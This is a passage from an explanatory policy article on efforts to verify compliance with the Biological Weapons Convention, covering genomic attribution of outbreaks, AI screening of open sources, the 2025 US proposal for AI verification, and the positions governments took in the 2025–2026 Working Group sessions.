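The Working Group is not negotiating a protocol. It plans to set up another group, open to all members, which would meet for 20 days a year to study verification. The support unit estimates that this would cost about $600,000 a year, almost a third of the convention's present budget. Governments have not thoroughly examined the technical methods of verification since the VEREX experts reported in 1993. Delegates at the December 2025 session pointed out that a new organisation would be at least a decade away even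 if negotiations on a binding agreement began immediately.

### Tracing an outbreak from its genome

Scientists can now read a microbe's whole genome within hours and compare it with others. When cholera broke out in Haiti in 2010, people suspected that UN peacekeepers from Nepal had brought it. The following year, researchers found that the Haitian bacteria were almost identical to samples from Nepal. They could make this comparison because Nepalese scientists had collected and shared samples. A government that had released a microbe from a secret laboratory would not share its samples.

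The 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk illustrates the limits of genetic evidence. In 2016 scientists published a genome recovered from victims' preserved tissue. It resembled natural strains and had no sign of genetic engineering, so it alone would not have shown that the spores came from a military plant. Meselson's team had traced the spores to the plant using interviews and maps.

Engineered microbes may contain better clues about who made them, because laboratories tend to have their own habits when they design DNA. Given a piece of engineered DNA, the best computer program in a 2020 competition picked the correct laboratory from more than a thousand about 80% of the time. However, all the laboratories had put earlier designs in a public collection. A secret military laboratory would have no public designs and could imitate another laboratory's.

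These methods would strengthen the secretary-general's investigations, and the prospect of being identified might deter some attackers. They need an outbreak or a sample, so they do little to find a weapons programme before anyone uses a weapon. They also leave room for political argument. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and governments still disagree about where the virus came from.

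### Searching public records

Governments and independent researchers can also learn a lot from satellite images, scientific papers, patents, trade records and job advertisements. Suppliers' trade records, for example, helped UN inspectors expose Iraq's programme. This research places little burden on companies, because it uses information that is already available.

Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, suggests using AI to scan public sources for hints of covert weapons programmes. AI could search far more of this material than human analysts can, but such programmes would be hard to pick out because they are rare and legitimate laboratories are common.

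Suppose a country has 5,000 relevant sites, one of which makes weapons. An AI system has a 90% chance of flagging the weapons site, but also flags 1% of the others. It would produce about 50 false alarms, so each flagged site would have less than a 2% chance of being the weapons site, which is too low for any government to fairly accuse another.

The system could still make visits much more useful. Ten visits to flagged sites would have about an 18% chance of reaching the weapons site, compared with 0.2% for ten visits to sites chosen at random. These numbers are invented, and the real error rates would be hard to measure because developers have so few known weapons programmes to test a system on. A violator could also publish misleading information once it knew that a machine was reading its publications. Some delegations in the Working Group have already objected to using open sources in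 verification.

### Trump's proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He linked the plan to the COVID-19 pandemic, which he blamed on "reckless experiments overseas". The mention of verification surprised diplomats because the United States had ended the protocol talks. Fluegel reports that Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant".

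The announcement contained almost no detail, and little followed that autumn. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a blogger with 29 years' experience of BWC meetings, the White House published no plan, and the United States submitted no paper to the Working Group that December. American officials did hold a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, where Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures". His examples were more modest and included helping countries fill in their confidence-building forms, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains, spotting outbreaks early and improving DNA screening.

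Most of these uses of AI would be worthwhile, but none would show whether a particular government was complying with the convention. An official could use AI to complete a form faster and still leave out a secret laboratory. According to The Trench, the speakers avoided the question when someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how the United States would prepare AI for verification and maintain confidence in it.

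A shared system would also raise problems of trust. Intelligence agencies would hesitate to train it on classified information that other members might extract, but without that information the system would lack some of the best evidence. Guthrie adds that users often cannot see how an AI system reached its answer. An accused government could therefore easily dismiss the system's findings, especially if an American company had built it.

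Fluegel accepts that AI cannot close the gap in the convention, but argues that diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening. An administration that distrusts international organisations might support this one if that gave it a way to export American technology. By early December 2025, though, Fluegel was warning that the opportunity might disappear because Washington had taken no further action. At the Working Group's 2026 meetings, American delegates mostly argued about older questions, such as which parts of the treaty verification should cover.

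### Is verification impossible?

Some BWC experts increasingly doubt that compliance can be verified, Fluegel writes, because the same equipment can produce a treatment or a weapon. More inspectors would not necessarily solve this. Guthrie notes that members could expect roughly twice as many projects from doubling their spending on cooperation, but doubling spending on verification would not double anyone's confidence in compliance.

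This argument is convincing if verification has to prove that a country has no biological weapons, but no arms control treaty has met that standard. New START's inspectors could have missed a few extra warheads, and the IAEA cannot measure every kilogram of plutonium in a large plant. Those systems were still useful because a violation big enough to matter would probably have left evidence.

Biology is a harder case, because a small stock of a contagious microbe could do enormous damage. Even a good inspection system would probably miss a programme with one laboratory and a few scientists.

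Governments that want biological weapons for military use have usually built large programmes, and partial transparency makes these harder to run in secret. If the Soviet Union had needed to declare Biopreparat's institutes and receive visitors, it would have had to falsify records and keep more scientists away from their foreign colleagues. Otherwise, it would have had to move the work to undeclared sites, where satellites or a defector might have exposed it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that secrecy also slows a programme down, so rules that forced a government to be more secretive would slow its programme further.

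Weak inspections could do harm. A violator could cite uneventful visits as proof of innocence, and other governments might relax. Inspections would also sometimes bring unfair suspicion on honest laboratories. Both problems would be smaller if inspectors reported only what they had checked and did not certify a whole country as compliant. Such reports would provide less assurance than the IAEA does, but considerably more than BWC members have now.

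### What governments want

American policy has changed more in tone than in substance. DiNanno said in December 2025 that the world needed "new thinking" that might lead to effective verification. Two months later, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States proposed that the planned group on verification consider only Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require countries to destroy existing ones. In August the United States questioned references to "legally binding" measures. Many developing countries want verification to also cover Article X, so that they could challenge countries that refuse to export equipment to them.

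Russia says it wants a binding agreement, yet it has repeatedly stopped other members from making progress. In December 2024 it blocked a plan for a special conference to set up the two new bodies. Its objections to observers taking part also prevented any real discussion at the convention's annual meetings in 2023, 2024 and 2025. At the December 2025 session of the Working Group, Russian diplomats spoke more often than anyone else. Guthrie could not tell whether they cared about the details or were trying to use up the time.

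In a November 2025 policy paper, China restated its support for a binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". It has also asked members to recognise the Tianjin guidelines for scientists, which it helped develop. The United States backed those guidelines in 2022 but now wants to delete the reference to them, though they are voluntary and following them would disclose nothing about anyone's laboratories. Rivalry between the two countries seems a likelier reason for the US change of position than any burden the guidelines would impose.

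EU governments want binding verification eventually, and support peer review and other voluntary steps in the meantime. The EU also pays for BWC projects and for experts from poorer countries to attend meetings. It therefore has an unusual stake in two procedural disputes, one over observers' rights and the other over donations from non-members.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has long called for a binding agreement that treats all members equally and includes peaceful cooperation. Its members do not always act together. Iran weakened the outcome of the last two review conferences by withholding its consent, and insists that the Working Group give all seven subjects equal treatment. Husham Ahmed, a Pakistani diplomat, has spent much of the process finding compromises. When the 2025 annual meeting collapsed, South Africa, speaking for African members,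 complained that the lack of discussion could reduce confidence in the convention.

These disputes are difficult to settle because the Working Group decides by consensus. A few governments want every body the group creates to follow the same rule. Others reply that consensus now lets any single government block a decision.

### The last two sessions

When the Working Group met in August 2026, delegates had accepted many paragraphs in private consultations. Meyer, the chairman, expected them to confirm these quickly in the formal meeting, but several refused. He ended the first day early, calling himself "really disappointed", and told everyone to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

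The rest of the week went better, mostly because small groups took over the hardest topics. They agreed that the science panel would report every year, settled the text on confidence-building measures and resolved most of the wording on what the verification group would discuss. Iran and the United States both asked for more time on the same paragraph.

By the end of August, members had provisionally accepted 93.5% of the draft report, up from about half the previous December. The percentage overstates how secure this agreement was, because members can withdraw every concession if they do not accept the whole document. The remaining disputes included sanctions, the consensus rule and the powers of the annual meeting. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes controls on transfers of biological technology as deeply contested.

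The final session began with five working days left. In a video message, UN secretary-general António Guterres warned that biological weapons "could unleash a catastrophe from which the world never recovers" (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). He pointed out that the convention still lacks a permanent science body, a cooperation mechanism and any means of checking compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The session was due to close on 11 December, and the annual meeting that follows will set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027.

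An agreement in December would not bring any of the proposals into force. The Review Conference would have to adopt them, again by consensus, and could reopen the text. Meyer wants the conference to put some decisions into effect immediately, because a slower process could delay them until the following conference in 2032. The full first set of measures would cost about $4–6 million a year, which is two to three times the convention's present budget but less than a tenth of what the OPCW spends.

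The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, fears that the process "risks imploding" if the talks fail. Some delegates have begun to ask whether they should use the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. It bans the use of biological weapons and has no equivalent of Article X, so members could improve investigations of attacks without first settling the argument over technology. But the protocol does not ban possessing biological weapons, and a forum based on it would have no obvious reason to look for a secret programme in peacetime.
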